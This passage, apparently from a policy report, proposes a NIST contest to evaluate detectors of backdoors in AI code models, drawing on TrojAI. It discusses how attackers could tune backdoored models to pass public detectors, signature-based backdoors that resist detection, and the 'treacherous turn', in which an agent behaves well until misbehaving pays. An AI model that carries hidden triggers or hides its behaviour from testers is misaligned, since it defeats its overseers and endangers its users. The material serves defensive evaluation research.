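During the attack rounds, a rival would send NIST a backdoored model and its trigger. NIST would check that the trigger worked and that the model still wrote good code, and then run the published detectors on it. Designers could repair their detectors after the first round but not after the second. NIST has some experience with this kind of contest from its NIST GenAI program, in which some teams generate text, images or code and others try to detect it.

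The false alarm limit would be four in 1,000 clean models because a detector that wrongly flagged 1 percent of them would have only about a 3 percent chance of passing. A detector that passed would therefore almost certainly have a lower rate. The limit would not be unreasonably strict, since a detector with a true rate of 0.2 percent would pass about 95 percent of the time.

Even with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, most alarms could be false. Suppose 1 in every 1,000 models on a public website has a backdoor, and a detector finds 90 percent of them. Among 100,000 models, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 999, so only about one alarm in 12 would be real. An alarm should therefore lead to a closer examination, such as a longer search for the trigger, and should not by itself get a model banned.

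The selection rule uses the worst result because an attacker can choose the kind of backdoor. Suppose one detector finds 99 percent of the backdoors of each of four kinds but only 20 percent of a fifth kind, and another finds 80 percent of all five. The first has the better average, about 83 percent, but attackers would soon learn to use the fifth kind. This rule also avoids most of the disagreement over weights that helped rule out a points system for AES. People would still have to decide which kinds of backdoor to include and whether an attack was realistic.

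In the final, a detector that used its full allowance on all 2,000 models would need 384,000 chip-hours, or about $770,000 at $2 an hour. Testing five such finalists would cost more than a third of the AI center's $10 million annual budget. NIST could save money by dropping weak entries early. NIST (2019) did something similar in face recognition, where developers had to do well at comparing two photos before they could enter the harder database search.

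Given TrojAI's results, every detector might well fail. NIST could then publish the competition's results without issuing a standard, and federal agencies would at least learn not to rely on a scanner to clear a model from an unknown source.

### Would entrants just learn the test?

Some TrojAI teams tuned their detectors to the models they were given. In a 2021 round, three successive entries from one team did very well on the public models and badly on the withheld ones. Detectors that did well in one round often did badly on models from another. But the evaluators saw no sign that teams were learning the hidden answers by submitting repeatedly, since scores on the second set were not much better than on the third. Withheld models are therefore a good defense, and attacks by rivals would add cases that no designer had prepared for.

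The more serious problem is that people would have planted every backdoor in the contest. TrojAI's evaluators also looked for a "treacherous turn", in which an agent behaves well until misbehaving benefits it. They could easily plant one, but none appeared during ordinary training, even in simulated worlds whose rewards should have encouraged it. If a frontier model developed hidden behavior without any attacker, it might look nothing like the planted kind. NIST could deal with this only by limiting its claim to planted backdoors of the listed kinds. A clean result would not mean that the model had no hidden tendencies.

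### Would publication help attackers?

Unlike a cipher, a backdoor detector has no secret key to protect it once it is public. An attacker with a copy could keep adjusting a backdoored model until it passed. Randomizing parts of the test would help a little, since a model that passed one run might fail the next, but the attacker could also run the test many times.

The detection method would be hard to keep secret. A useful standard would need hundreds of laboratories and companies to run the detector, and one of them would probably leak it. An attacker might not need a copy if a website scanned every uploaded model and reported the result. If the method is public, defenders can at least find its weaknesses as soon as attackers do. NIST could also give designers 90 days to respond before publishing a successful attack.

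Part of the objection remains, for a mathematical reason. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to build a backdoor from a digital signature. An input triggers the backdoor only if it contains a valid signature, so only the holder of the private key can use it. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody could find such a backdoor by studying the model's answers, whatever questions they chose. For some simple kinds of model, having the weights would not help either. A competition could therefore find a detector that catches ordinary attackers, but a detector that relies only on a model's answers can't be guaranteed to catch the best ones.

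### Who could take part?

University teams wouldn't have to train frontier models for this contest. Models as large as TrojAI's fit on one server, and NIST could give every accepted team the same amount of computing time. The contest might still attract too few people. IARPA made TrojAI's datasets and leaderboard public, but Reese and colleagues admit they had hoped outside researchers would be more involved.

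A detector that works on small models may fail on large ones, as weight analysis tended to. Only the developers have the largest models, and they won't hand over the weights. Finalists could instead send their detectors to wherever the models are held, as in TrojAI. Under NIST's supervision, a developer would plant backdoors in some copies of its model, run the finalists' programs on its own computers and release only the scores.

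This would protect the company's secrets, but outsiders could not repeat the test. A developer could also choose an easy model or decline to take part. Anyone could check the detector's results on small models, but testing it on the most important ones would depend on a few companies' cooperation. Company secrecy is probably the hardest objection to overcome without a legal right of access.

Companies might also keep their best detectors to themselves. The AES competition suggests that some would share them, since IBM and RSA Laboratories entered ciphers knowing they could not charge royalties if they won. AI developers have another reason to share detectors, because they build on public data and software that others may have tampered with.

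### Would it finish in time?

TrojAI shows how quickly the subject can change during a contest. When IARPA announced the program in February 2019, OpenAI's new GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters. The first rounds dealt with image classifiers. By the time the final report appeared in 2026, the important models were far larger and many could act on their own. Reese and colleagues list large frontier models, advanced reasoning models and agents among the subjects the program did not cover.

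The hypothetical contest would take about 18 months from call to decision, less than half as long as the AES competition. Developers would still release several generations of models in that time. NIST could keep the contest open after its first choice, as it does with face recognition, and adopt a better detector when one appeared. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, similarly plans to update its *AI Forge Report* (2026) every six months. The report sets out research challenges agreed with eight frontier AI companies and officials from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies.

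But a faster contest leaves less time for attacks. Two four-month rounds would provide much weaker evidence than SIKE had when it was broken after 11 years. Longer rounds would provide better evidence, but the models tested might no longer be in use. This would be less of a problem for detectors that need only a model's answers, because they would not have to change with every new design. However, a signature-based backdoor is certain to defeat such detectors.
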